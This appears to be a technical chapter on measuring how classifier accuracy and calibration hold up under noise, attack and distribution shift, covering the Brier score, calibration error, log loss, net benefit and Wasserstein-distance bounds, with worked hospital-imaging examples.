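A short calculation relates stability to accuracy. Let e be the original error and Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) the change in the output. The error under stress is e + Δ, and its square is e² + 2eΔ + Δ². The rise in MSE is therefore the average of Δ² plus twice the average of eΔ. Large changes in the output can have little effect on the MSE if they tend to correct existing errors. If the changes tend to reinforce those errors, even small ones can raise the MSE by much more than the average of Δ².

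The stressed RMSE can't exceed the clean RMSE plus the root mean square of Δ, so measuring Δ limits how much worse the error can get. A hospital that knows the clean RMSE for a set of films could add noise to the same films, measure Δ, and bound the new RMSE without looking at the diagnoses again. Levene and Harris mention the stricter approach of proving a Lipschitz bound, a limit K such that |Δ| ≤ K‖δ‖ for every change δ. They note that this takes more computation and restricts the functions a network can represent.

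### The Brier score

If pᵢ is the predicted probability of disease and yᵢ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, the Brier score is

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A sick patient with a forecast of 0.49 contributes a squared error of 0.26, and one with a forecast of 0.01 contributes 0.98, so the Brier score distinguishes two misses that count equally in the false negative rate. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, each error contributes 1 and each correct prediction contributes 0, so its Brier score is the share of cases it gets wrong.

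Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts. His version sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, while the binary formula counts only one of the two. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the binary formula gives 0.3² = 0.09. Brier's version adds another 0.3² for the probability of no rain, which gives 0.18. Both versions are in use. For classifiers with many classes, Levene and Harris sum over the classes and halve the result, so that a completely wrong prediction scores 1 instead of 2. One model may therefore seem to have half the error of another only because the two were scored with different formulas.

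The score also has a property that makes it suitable for judging probabilities. Suppose that the true probability of disease is q and the model outputs p. The disease occurs with probability q and then costs (1 − p)². Otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected score only by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

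Absolute error lacks this property. When q is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.3. This happens because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of outcomes coded 0 and 1 is the more common outcome. Squared error is minimized by the mean, which is the frequency of 1s. A developer who selected models by MAE would therefore favor overconfident ones.

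### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A rise in the Brier score under stress can mean that the probabilities no longer match the frequencies, or that the model no longer separates sick patients from healthy ones. Allan Murphy published a decomposition in 1973 that distinguishes the two. Group together all cases with the same forecast. In group k there are n_k cases with forecast p_k, and the event occurs in a share o_k of them. Its share over all n cases is ō. Then

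BS = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how far the event's frequency in each group differs from its overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is.

If a model always forecasts 0.9 and the event occurs 90% of the time, its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. All of this is uncertainty, because the forecast is perfectly calibrated. If the event occurs only 60% of the time, the score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, of which (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 is miscalibration and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 is uncertainty. Resolution is zero in both cases, since there is only one group. Most of the rise from 0.09 to 0.33 therefore comes from outcomes that are harder to predict,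 and changing the forecast to 0.6 would lower the score by only 0.09.

With two groups, the decomposition can separate kinds of damage that the total score combines. In the next table, half of the patients are ill, and the model places half of all patients in a high-risk group and the rest in a low-risk group.

| Condition | Forecasts | Observed frequencies | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
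|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Information lost, forecasts unchanged | 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Information lost, forecasts adjusted to match | 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Information kept, forecasts squeezed together | 0.55 and 0.45 | 90% and 10% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The last two conditions have almost the same score but need different responses. In the last condition, the groups are as distinct as they were in the clean test, so relabelling 0.55 as 0.9 and 0.45 as 0.1 restores the score of 0.09. In the third, the forecasts are already calibrated, so relabelling them would not improve the score. Blur has removed the information, and only a better image or a better model would recover it.

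Uncertainty is 0.25 in every row. It stays constant in any paired test because the patients are the same, so any change in the score comes from reliability and resolution. In a test at another hospital, all three terms can change.

### Expected calibration error

A network rarely outputs exactly the same probability twice, so grouping its cases by identical forecasts leaves one case in each group. Testers sort the forecasts into bins instead. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares two averages in each bin b, the confidence (the probability that the model gives to the class it chooses) and the accuracy (the share of those choices that are right):

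ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

ECE is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average, but it depends on how the predictions are binned. For example, a classifier might be right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.6 and 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, with equal numbers of each. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.3.

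Narrower bins prevent this cancellation but contain fewer cases, so chance produces larger gaps between accuracy and confidence. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence is always close to 0.8, its accuracy will differ from its confidence by about 3 points on average in a bin of 100 cases, and by about 10 points in a bin of 10. The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these gaps accumulate across bins instead of cancelling. A tester who compares a clean test of 50,000 images with a stressed test of 500 may see a rise in ECE that comes only from the smaller sample.

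ECE also does not measure resolution, so a model that calls every patient healthy with a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero in a population where 60% are healthy. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, transfer calibrated scores from one dataset to another and use the Brier score and log loss as their primary measures, because the choice of bins affects calibration summaries. ECE is still useful alongside the Brier score if both tests use the same bins and sample sizes.

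### Scores from different populations

A model that predicts the base rate π for every patient has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. At that 1% base rate, a model can therefore get a seemingly excellent score of 0.01 without using any information about individual patients.

The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with that baseline:

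BSS = 1 − BS / [π(1 − π)].

A perfect model has a skill of 1, the baseline has 0, and a model worse than the baseline has a negative value. For example, a classifier might have a Brier score of 0.15 in a clinic where half of the patients are ill and 0.009 in a screening programme where 1% are. The Brier score is far lower in the screening programme, but so is the skill, at 9% compared with 40% in the clinic. The constant forecast of 0.9 for an event that occurs 60% of the time has a skill of −38%.

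The correction is only partial, because populations with the same base rate can differ in how predictable they are. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, considers three populations in which half of the people have the outcome. In the first, everyone has a true risk of 50%. In the second, the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the third, half are certain to have the outcome and the rest are certain not to. Forecasts that equal each person's true risk have expected Brier scores of 0.25, about 0.17 and 0, and skill scores of 0, 33% and 100%, although no forecaster could improve on any of them. Hoessly therefore advises against comparing even the skill score across datasets, and recommends comparing a model with the baseline and with other models on the same population.

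This shows why two of the five misconceptions that Hoessly describes are wrong. A perfect model of uncertain outcomes outputs probabilities between 0 and 1 and can't score 0, so a Brier score of 0 does not indicate a perfect model and might indicate an error in the analysis. A score close to the baseline does not prove that a model is useless, since everyone's true risk may be close to the average.

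A good model can score worse than the baseline by chance, especially in small samples, and the belief that it can't is a third misconception. In simulations from a preprint, Hoessly (2025), a perfect model scored worse than the baseline in 2% to 6% of test sets of 300 cases, depending on how the true risks were distributed. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, its score fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of such test sets. Two hospitals with 300 patients each could therefore report scores 0.03 apart for a model that works equally well in both.

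A worse model can also have a lower Brier score than a better one if the two are tested on different datasets. Under the expected-score formula, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the score. If the true risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the score of a perfect forecast rises by 0.07, from 0.09 to 0.16. In the preprint's simulations, a model of osteoporosis risk that overstated every risk by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064, while a perfect model of smoking had 0.168. A stress test on new patients can likewise make a model look better or worse than it is.

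The last misconception is that a low Brier score implies good calibration. In the preprint's simulation with evenly spread risks, adding 0.1 to every forecast and adding or subtracting 0.1 at random gave the same median score, 0.176, but only the first made the average forecast too high. Hoessly also gives an example with two patients. Model A outputs their true risks, 0.3 and 0.7, and has an expected score of 0.21. Model B outputs 0.445 and 1 for patients whose true risks are 0.2 and 0.8. Hoessly gives B's expected score as 0.2, but the formula gives 0.21, the same as A's. Changing B's first output to 0.4 corrects the example, because B's expected score is then 0.20, lower than A's, although its forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average.

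### A calibrated model in a new place

The same algebra gives the cost of taking a model from one population to another. Write S for the source population, T for the target, and η_S(x) and η_T(x) for the true probability of disease given the film x in each. Alpay and Alpay split the Brier score of any model g on the target into

E_T[(g(X) − Y)²] = E_T[(g(X) − η_T(X))²] + E_T[η_T(X)(1 − η_T(X))].

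The second term is the score of a perfect forecaster on the target, and the first is the model's excess. If the model learned the source population perfectly, so that g = η_S, the excess is

E_T[(η_S(X) − η_T(X))²].

Under pure covariate shift, the two probabilities are equal and the excess is zero. The Brier score can still rise because the target may contain more films that are hard to judge. Retraining on the same kind of film would not lower it.

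Label shift does create an excess. If the base rate rises from 10% to 50% and diseased and healthy films look as they did before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease for every film by nine. A probability of 0.1 in the source becomes 0.5 in the target, and 0.5 becomes 0.9. The old forecast is too low by 0.4 in both cases, which adds 0.16 to the expected squared error. Under concept shift, the excess depends on how much the definition or the disease has changed, and it can't be determined from the inputs alone.

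A model can be perfectly calibrated on the source and still be far from η_S. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young, with a true risk of 0.1, and half are old, with a true risk of 0.5. A model that gives every patient a risk of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated there, since 30% of the patients are ill. At a hospital where 80% of patients are old, 42% are ill and the model is miscalibrated, although the true risk in each age group is the same. The zero excess under covariate shift applies to a model that outputs the true risk for each input, which calibration on the source does not establish. The formula also does not cover films of a kind that never occurs in the source, because η_S is undefined for them.

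### Log loss

Log loss is another strictly proper score. It is −ln(p) when the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) when it does not, averaged over the cases. It differs from the Brier score mostly in that it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, so it hardly changes as the forecast falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the log loss doubles. If an attacker pushed a classifier from the first row to the third, the Brier score would rise by three quarters of its range, almost all of it in the first step, while the log loss would rise about equally in both steps.

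Log loss is also more sensitive than the Brier score to mistakes about rare events. Suppose a failure has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 10,000. Compared with forecasting the true probability, this raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.1% but the expected log loss by about 18%. Hoessly gives a similar example from earlier work, in which an event has a probability of 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out gets the better Brier score. Its expected log loss is infinite.

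A single event that occurs after a forecast of exactly 0 makes the average log loss infinite for the whole test set. Testers usually replace such forecasts with a very small number. Alpay and Alpay use 10⁻¹², which limits the loss for one case to 27.6. A floor of 10⁻⁶ would limit it to 13.8. When a stressed model makes many mistakes with complete confidence, its log loss therefore depends largely on the tester's choice of floor.

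Random noise affects the two scores differently from an attack. For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* gives the approximate rise in log loss as

½σ²‖β‖² p(1 − p),

where β holds the weights. The rise does not depend on the outcome. It is largest at p = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99. Small random noise therefore mostly affects cases about which the model was already unsure, and leaves its confident predictions nearly as they were, including the wrong ones.

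### Are these scores useful for decisions?

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, and a model whose probabilities are better on average may not lead to better treatment. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score should not decide which model a clinic uses. In one of their examples, 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Missing the spread lets the cancer return, while removing the nodes unnecessarily is fairly harmless. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and another has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%.

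If we treat each result as a forecast of 0 or 1, the specific test has a Brier score of 0.14 and the sensitive test 0.41. Replacing 0 and 1 with the actual frequency of disease after each result brings the scores closer together, at 0.117 and 0.139. The specific test still has the lower, and therefore better, score even though it misses half of the cancers, because most patients have no spread and it makes fewer errors overall.

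Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. It is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. A t of 5% means leaving a case untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. At that threshold, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific one 0.098. Treating everybody has a Brier score of 0.80, yet its net benefit of 0.158 is also higher than the specific test's.

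The same reversal occurs with miscalibrated models. In their example, a model that overestimates risk has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). This matters in a robustness test because stress may push probabilities up or down, and the safer failure can have the worse Brier score.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the disagreement to an average over thresholds. Suppose a false positive carries a penalty of c and a false negative a penalty of 1 − c, and the doctor treats whenever the predicted probability exceeds c. A healthy patient with a predicted probability of p then incurs a penalty of c whenever c is below p, which averages to p²/2 over all c from 0 to 1. For a sick patient, the average is (1 − p)²/2.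 The Brier score is therefore twice the average penalty when every value of c counts equally. (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.) Log loss averages the same penalties with the weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which gives more influence to decisions where one error is far worse than the other.

This explains the result for the two lymph-node tests. The average loss is 0.01 + 0.39c for the sensitive test and 0.10 − 0.06c for the specific one, so the sensitive test is better when c is below 0.2. The full average includes every c up to 1, and most of those values would apply only if unnecessary surgery were a serious harm, which no surgeon in this example believes. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over plausible values. Over the range from 5% to 20%, the average loss is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one, which agrees with the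 ranking by net benefit.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Assel and colleagues say they are not arguing against the Brier score in general and have used it themselves early in model development. Flores and colleagues accept that the full average can include irrelevant decisions. The bounded version still requires someone to decide which costs are plausible, but a range is easier to agree on than a single threshold. The ordinary Brier score is a reasonable summary when a tester doesn't know how people will use a model, but a score restricted to the relevant decision is more informative if that decision is known.

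For simplicity, Flores and colleagues assume that the base rate is the same in training and in use, and that the user always sets the threshold at c. The first assumption fails under label shift, although the link between the Brier score and the average cost still holds on whatever data the tester scores. The second is more restrictive, because when stress has damaged a model's calibration, c is no longer the best threshold, and a clinic that noticed could recalibrate the model or move the threshold. The Brier score under stress therefore measures the cost to a user who does neither.

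## Theory: Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance can be computed without diagnoses, so a hospital that installs a new scanner can compare the new images with the old ones within days. The distance measures how far the data have shifted, but further assumptions are needed for it to limit how much worse a model can perform on the new images.

### Least-cost transport

Treat a distribution as a total mass of 1 spread over the possible inputs. A transport plan lists how much mass to move from each place in the old distribution P to each place in the new distribution Q, and its cost is the average distance that the mass travels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, define it as

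W₁(P, Q) = min E‖Z − Z′‖,

where Z follows P, Z′ follows Q, and the minimum runs over every joint distribution of the two. Replacing the distance with its p-th power, and taking the p-th root of the result, gives the related distance W_p.

With a single feature, W₁ can be calculated by hand. Suppose three films from the old scanner have average brightnesses of 1, 2 and 4, and three from the new one have 2, 4 and 6. The plan with the least total movement matches the values in order, from darkest to brightest. The moves are 1, 2 and 2, so W₁ is their average, 5/3, or about 1.67. Matching in order is always optimal in one dimension, and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) notes that the same plan is optimal for every W_p with p above 1.

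If the two samples differ in size, we can use cumulative distribution functions instead. Let F(x) be the share of old films with brightness x or less, and G(x) the same share for new films. Then

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

which is the area between the two curves. The three old and three new films give the same answer as before:

| Brightness | F | G | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
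| 2 to 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 |
| Total | | | 5/3 |

De Angelis and Gray (2021) give a short proof in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*. The idea is that F(x) − G(x) is the net mass that has to cross x on its way from P to Q. Adding this up over all x counts each piece of mass once for every unit of distance it travels.

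W₁ does not distinguish a few large moves from many small ones. Suppose every old film has the same brightness. If 1% of the new films are brighter by 100, W₁ is 1, the same as if all of them were brighter by 1. W₂ is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so W₂ is the better choice when testers are worried about rare but extreme inputs.

### When two distributions do not overlap

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. It compares the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same input, and it is infinite if P assigns some probability to an input that is impossible under Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, but it equals ln 2, about 0.69, whenever the distributions don't overlap.

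*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) compares a distribution with all its mass at 0 to one with all its mass at 10. W₁ is 10, because all the mass has to move a distance of 10. If the second mass is at 1 instead, W₁ falls to 1, while the KL divergence remains infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence remains 0.69. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives a similar example with points spread evenly along two parallel lines. W₁ equals the gap between the lines and shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach each other, while the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences do not change until the lines coincide.

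Similarly, if a new scanner prints a border on every film, none of its films could have come from the old scanner, so the KL divergence is infinite whether the border is barely visible or solid black. W₁, by contrast, increases as the border gets darker. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, has the same limitation as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as every new value lies above every old one, and moving the new values further away doesn't change it.

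Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out a related problem with finite samples. Any distribution within a finite KL divergence of a sample, as they measure it, must give positive probability to each data point in that sample. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point, so if the true distribution is continuous, it is never among the candidates, however many films the hospital has collected.

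In practice, testers make the KL divergence finite by sorting inputs into bins or fitting smooth curves to them. With bins, it still does not depend on how far apart the bins are. But the KL divergence has one advantage over W₁: it stays the same when brightness is converted to another unit.

### Inputs and outputs

W₁ measures the size of a shift in a model's inputs, and some monitoring systems raise an alarm when such a distance passes a limit. It can also compare the model's outputs before and after stress to measure how far they have moved.

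Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, used Wasserstein distance to compare model outputs. They tested 15 models that rate the quality of images or videos, using nine attacks designed to raise the ratings without improving the quality. For each model, they computed W₁ between the ratings before and after the attack, and made it negative if the average rating fell. They also reported the average gain in rating.

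W₁ and the average gain agree to three decimal places for 13 of the 15 models. The difference between two means equals ∫(F − G), while W₁ is ∫|F − G|. These have the same size if the curves F and G never cross, in which case W₁ adds no information to the average. The largest disagreement was for the model MANIQA, with a W₁ of 0.175 and an average gain of 0.104. This is probably because three of the nine attacks lowered its ratings, and rises and falls cancel in an average but not in W₁.

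A paired test contains more information than W₁ uses. Matching each image with its own attacked version is one possible transport plan, and its cost is the average absolute change in rating. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one, so

|average change| ≤ W₁ ≤ average absolute change.

When the pairs are available, the average absolute change measures instability more completely than W₁. W₁ is useful for comparisons without pairs, such as between films from two different groups of patients.

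### From distance to expected loss

W₁ can limit the change in a model's loss if the loss does not change too steeply. Write z for a case, meaning an input together with its outcome, and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it. The loss has Lipschitz constant L if |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for every two cases. Take the cheapest plan, which pairs each old case Z with a new case Z′. Then

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E[ℓ(Z′) − ℓ(Z)] ≤ L · E‖Z′ − Z‖ = L · W₁(P, Q).

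Suppose a model measures tumour diameters on films, and its absolute error changes by at most 50 mm per unit of distance between films. If the films shift by a W₁ of 0.02 and the true diameter for each film stays the same, the average absolute error can rise by at most 50 × 0.02 = 1 mm.

No tighter bound based on W₁ and L alone is possible. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W₁ equals the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of E_Q[f] − E_P[f] over all functions f with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If P has all its mass at 0 and Q has all its mass at 10, the function f(x) = x gives the full difference of 10. A particular model may do much better than the bound if its loss hardly varies in the direction the data moved.

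Squared error on an unlimited range has no Lipschitz constant, since its slope keeps growing. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which every case starts at 0 and the loss is z². Moving 1% of the cases to 10 gives a W₁ of 0.1 and an average loss of 1. Moving 0.1% of them to 100 gives the same W₁ but an average loss of 10, and the loss can grow without limit in this way while W₁ stays at 0.1. A small W₁ therefore doesn't guarantee a small rise in MSE unless the range is limited. The Brier score is safer because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Its slope with respect to the forecast is at most 2, so if the outcomes stay the same, the score can rise by at most twice the average distance the forecasts move.

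For a neural network, the difficulty is the size of L. The usual quick estimate multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Ten layers with a factor of 3 each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Even for a W₁ of 0.001, the bound then allows the loss to rise by up to 59, so it is useless for a score that can't exceed 1. The true constant may be much smaller, but it is hard to compute, and one steep region anywhere in the input space can make it large. Antsiferova and colleagues mention such limitations, including the number of parameters in a network, before turning to attacks as a more general test.

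### Four counterexamples

Classification error has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes. Wasserstein distance is a poor guide to accuracy in at least four cases.

| What changes | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Positives at +0.01 and negatives at −0.01 swap sides of a boundary at 0 | At most 0.02 | Falls from 100% to 0% |
| A feature that the classifier ignores rises by 10 in every case | 10 | Stays the same |
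| Every label reverses while the inputs stay the same | 0 between inputs | Falls from 100% to 0% |
| A sick patient and a healthy one exchange scores | 0 between outputs | Falls from 100% to 0% |

When the positives and negatives swap sides, each case moves by 0.02, so W₁ is 0.02 if each case keeps its label. If the tester compares only the inputs and the two classes are equally common, W₁ is 0, because each of the two points holds the same share of the data as before.

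The ignored feature could be a serial number in the corner of each film. An alarm based on W₁ would go off, and staff would spend time investigating a model that works as well as before.

Reversing the labels is an extreme form of concept shift, and comparing inputs can't detect it, whichever distance the tester uses. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because it applies to inputs paired with their outcomes, and the distribution of those pairs moves a long way if the distance counts label changes. A tester who has only inputs can use the bound only by assuming that outcomes still depend on inputs as before and that this dependence is smooth.

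If a sick patient's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and a healthy patient's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the set of scores is unchanged, so W₁ is 0. The average absolute change is 0.8, however, and a test that compares each patient's two scores would reveal the failure.

Researchers have still used such distances to predict accuracy on new data. The counterexamples mean any success depends on the kinds of shift and model involved, not on the mathematics of W₁.

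To say something about accuracy, we also need to know how close the cases lie to the boundary. A correctly classified case becomes an error only if it moves at least as far as the boundary. If the average movement is W₁, then at most a share W₁/r of the cases can move by r or more. Hence, if labels travel with their cases,

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases within r of the boundary + W₁/r.

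If every case is at least a distance of 1 from the boundary and W₁ is 0.02, the error rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points. In the example with points at ±0.01, every case is close to the boundary, so the bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

### The worst distribution within a radius

W₁ can also define a set of possible futures. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses a model by its expected loss under the worst distribution Q within a distance ε of the data:

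max E_Q[ℓ] over all Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ε.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) states that, for a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case average loss over distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the data is at most the average loss on the data plus εL. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, for many losses, the exact worst case can be found efficiently by solving a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also global.

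To allow for the limits of a finite sample, they choose ε so that, with 95% confidence for example, the set contains the distribution that generated the data. The worst-case loss is then an upper confidence bound on the model's loss on new data from the same source. They find that the theoretical value of ε makes decisions too cautious in practice, and recommend choosing it by resampling the data. But resampling one hospital's films doesn't show how different the next hospital's will be, so to protect against a shift, someone has to decide how large a shift to expect.

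Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, extend the approach to neural networks, for which the exact problem is generally intractable. They replace the fixed radius with a price γ. An imagined adversary may move each case z₀ to any z, but pays γ times the squared distance, which gives the penalised loss

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²].

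For every γ, the worst expected loss over all distributions with an average squared movement of at most ρ is no more than γρ plus the average of φ. The γ that minimizes this bound makes it equal to the worst expected loss.

The loss ℓ(z) = az, which has constant slope a, illustrates this. The adversary moves each case by a/(2γ), the point where the penalty for moving slightly further equals the gain in loss. This raises the penalised loss by a²/(4γ). The upper bound on the rise is then γρ + a²/(4γ), which reaches its minimum of a√ρ at γ = a/(2√ρ). For a = 2 and ρ = 0.25, the best γ is 2, every case moves by 0.5, and the loss rises by 1.

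For a network, the adversary's problem is easy only if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough to outweigh its curvature. A large γ corresponds to a small radius, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. The guarantees also require smooth activation functions instead of the common ReLU, which has a kink. In their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the condition on γ held for 98% of the training images.

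The guarantee for new data adds a term for sampling error, and they acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. One version of this term grows with √(k/n) for k parameters and n examples. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, that factor alone is about 4, while an error rate can't exceed 1. They leave the term out of their plots of the guarantee.

The guarantee and the training method also depend on what the adversary may change. Sinha and colleagues give any change of label an infinite cost. The data distributions of two hospitals with base rates of 10% and 12% are then infinitely far apart, because no transport plan can turn one into the other without changing labels. The guarantee covers changes to the inputs within each class, but no finite radius covers even a slight label shift.

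The radius ε also differs from an ordinary attack budget, although papers use the same letter for both. Suppose a classifier gets ten films right, and the four nearest to the boundary lie at distances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. An attacker who may move each film by up to 0.02 can change one decision, giving an error rate of 10%. A W₁ radius of 0.02 limits only the average distance moved, so an adversary can move some films further than others. Each film holds a tenth of the mass, so moving the nearest three uses 0.001 + 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.015. The remaining 0.005 is enough to move a sixth of the fourth film's mass, and the worst error rate is about 32%. Some attacks in the literature use a transport budget of this kind.

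### Substitute losses can misrank models

Classification error on a single example jumps between 0 and 1, so researchers usually compute the worst case for a smoother loss, such as log loss. Ranking models by this worst-case loss may not give the same order as ranking them by worst-case accuracy. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that the two rankings always agree only if the loss is a positive multiple of the classification error plus an amount that depends only on the true label. Log loss does not have this form, because it varies among correct predictions.

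Le and colleagues prove that, for log loss and several other common losses, a model with a worst-case error rate close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than a model that never makes an error. This holds at any positive radius.

For example, with two classes, Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on every film. Model B gives it 0.49 on 90% of films and 0.99 on the other 10%. Suppose no change within the radius affects either model's outputs, so the ordinary scores are also the worst-case scores.

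| | Error rate | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 90% | 0.643 | 0.234 |

B has the better log loss and Brier score, though it is wrong on nine films out of ten. Each of its errors is by a small margin, and its few confident correct answers outweigh them.

The proof shows that such models exist but not that they are common, so Le and colleagues also compared trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the full test set, one of eight comparison models had both higher worst-case accuracy and higher worst-case log loss than the reference model. Le and colleagues also produced complete reversals, with one model wrong and the other right, but only by deliberately selecting single images. The worst cases in these comparisons come from a search, which may have missed worse ones.

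Model A is still the better choice for someone who acts on its decisions, but a constant prediction of 0.51 is almost useless to someone who needs probabilities. A tester who wants to know robust accuracy should measure it directly, and can still use a smooth loss to guide the search for attacks.

### Units and features

W₁ depends on the units of the data. Suppose that at a new hospital every patient is 3 years older and every tumour is 4 mm wider. With age in years and width in millimetres, W₁ is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With width in centimetres, it is √(3² + 0.4²), or about 3.03. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the training data removes the units, but it also gives equal weight to features that decide the diagnosis and features that the model does not use.

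The choice of norm also matters. According to Sinha and colleagues, the average MNIST image has a Euclidean length of 9.21 and a largest pixel value of 1.00. A radius of 1 is about a ninth of the average image's Euclidean length, but if the radius limits the largest change to any pixel, 1 is enough to turn any digit into any other. An even cruder choice is to count every move as 1, however short. The distance then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, and it no longer shows how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap.

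Pixel values can be a poor basis for comparing images. If a one-pixel white dot on a black image moves by one pixel, two pixel values change by 1 each, and the Euclidean distance between the images is √2. If the dot moves by ten pixels, the distance is still √2. Testers often avoid this problem by comparing features that a trained network extracts from the images. These features may correspond better to what a radiologist sees, but the distance also depends on the network. If the network discards the detail that has changed, W₁ between the features is zero. Two published distances are comparable only if they use the same features, scaling and norm.

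### Sample size

A hospital has only samples of films, not the full distributions, and W₁ between samples can be badly wrong when there are many features. For n films with d features, where d is above 2, the results that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use give an error of order n^(−1/d), so halving the error takes 2^d times as many films. At d = 10, that is 1,024 times as many, compared with four times as many for a single feature.

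This rate is an upper limit on the error, but the error is not much smaller when the data fill the space. If n points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, their spacing is about n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, a thousand points are about 0.5 apart, and a million points are still about 0.25 apart. Most of the cube is far from any sampled point, so W₁ between the sample and the full distribution is large. Real images vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so the error may shrink faster for them.

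Even two samples from the same scanner will therefore be some distance apart. Before interpreting the distance between old and new films, a tester should split the old films at random and measure the distance between the parts, using the same sample sizes as in the old-new comparison. If old and new films are 5.2 apart and two sets of old films are 5.0 apart, most of the 5.2 comes from sampling. Repeating the split many times shows how much the distance between sets of old films varies by chance.

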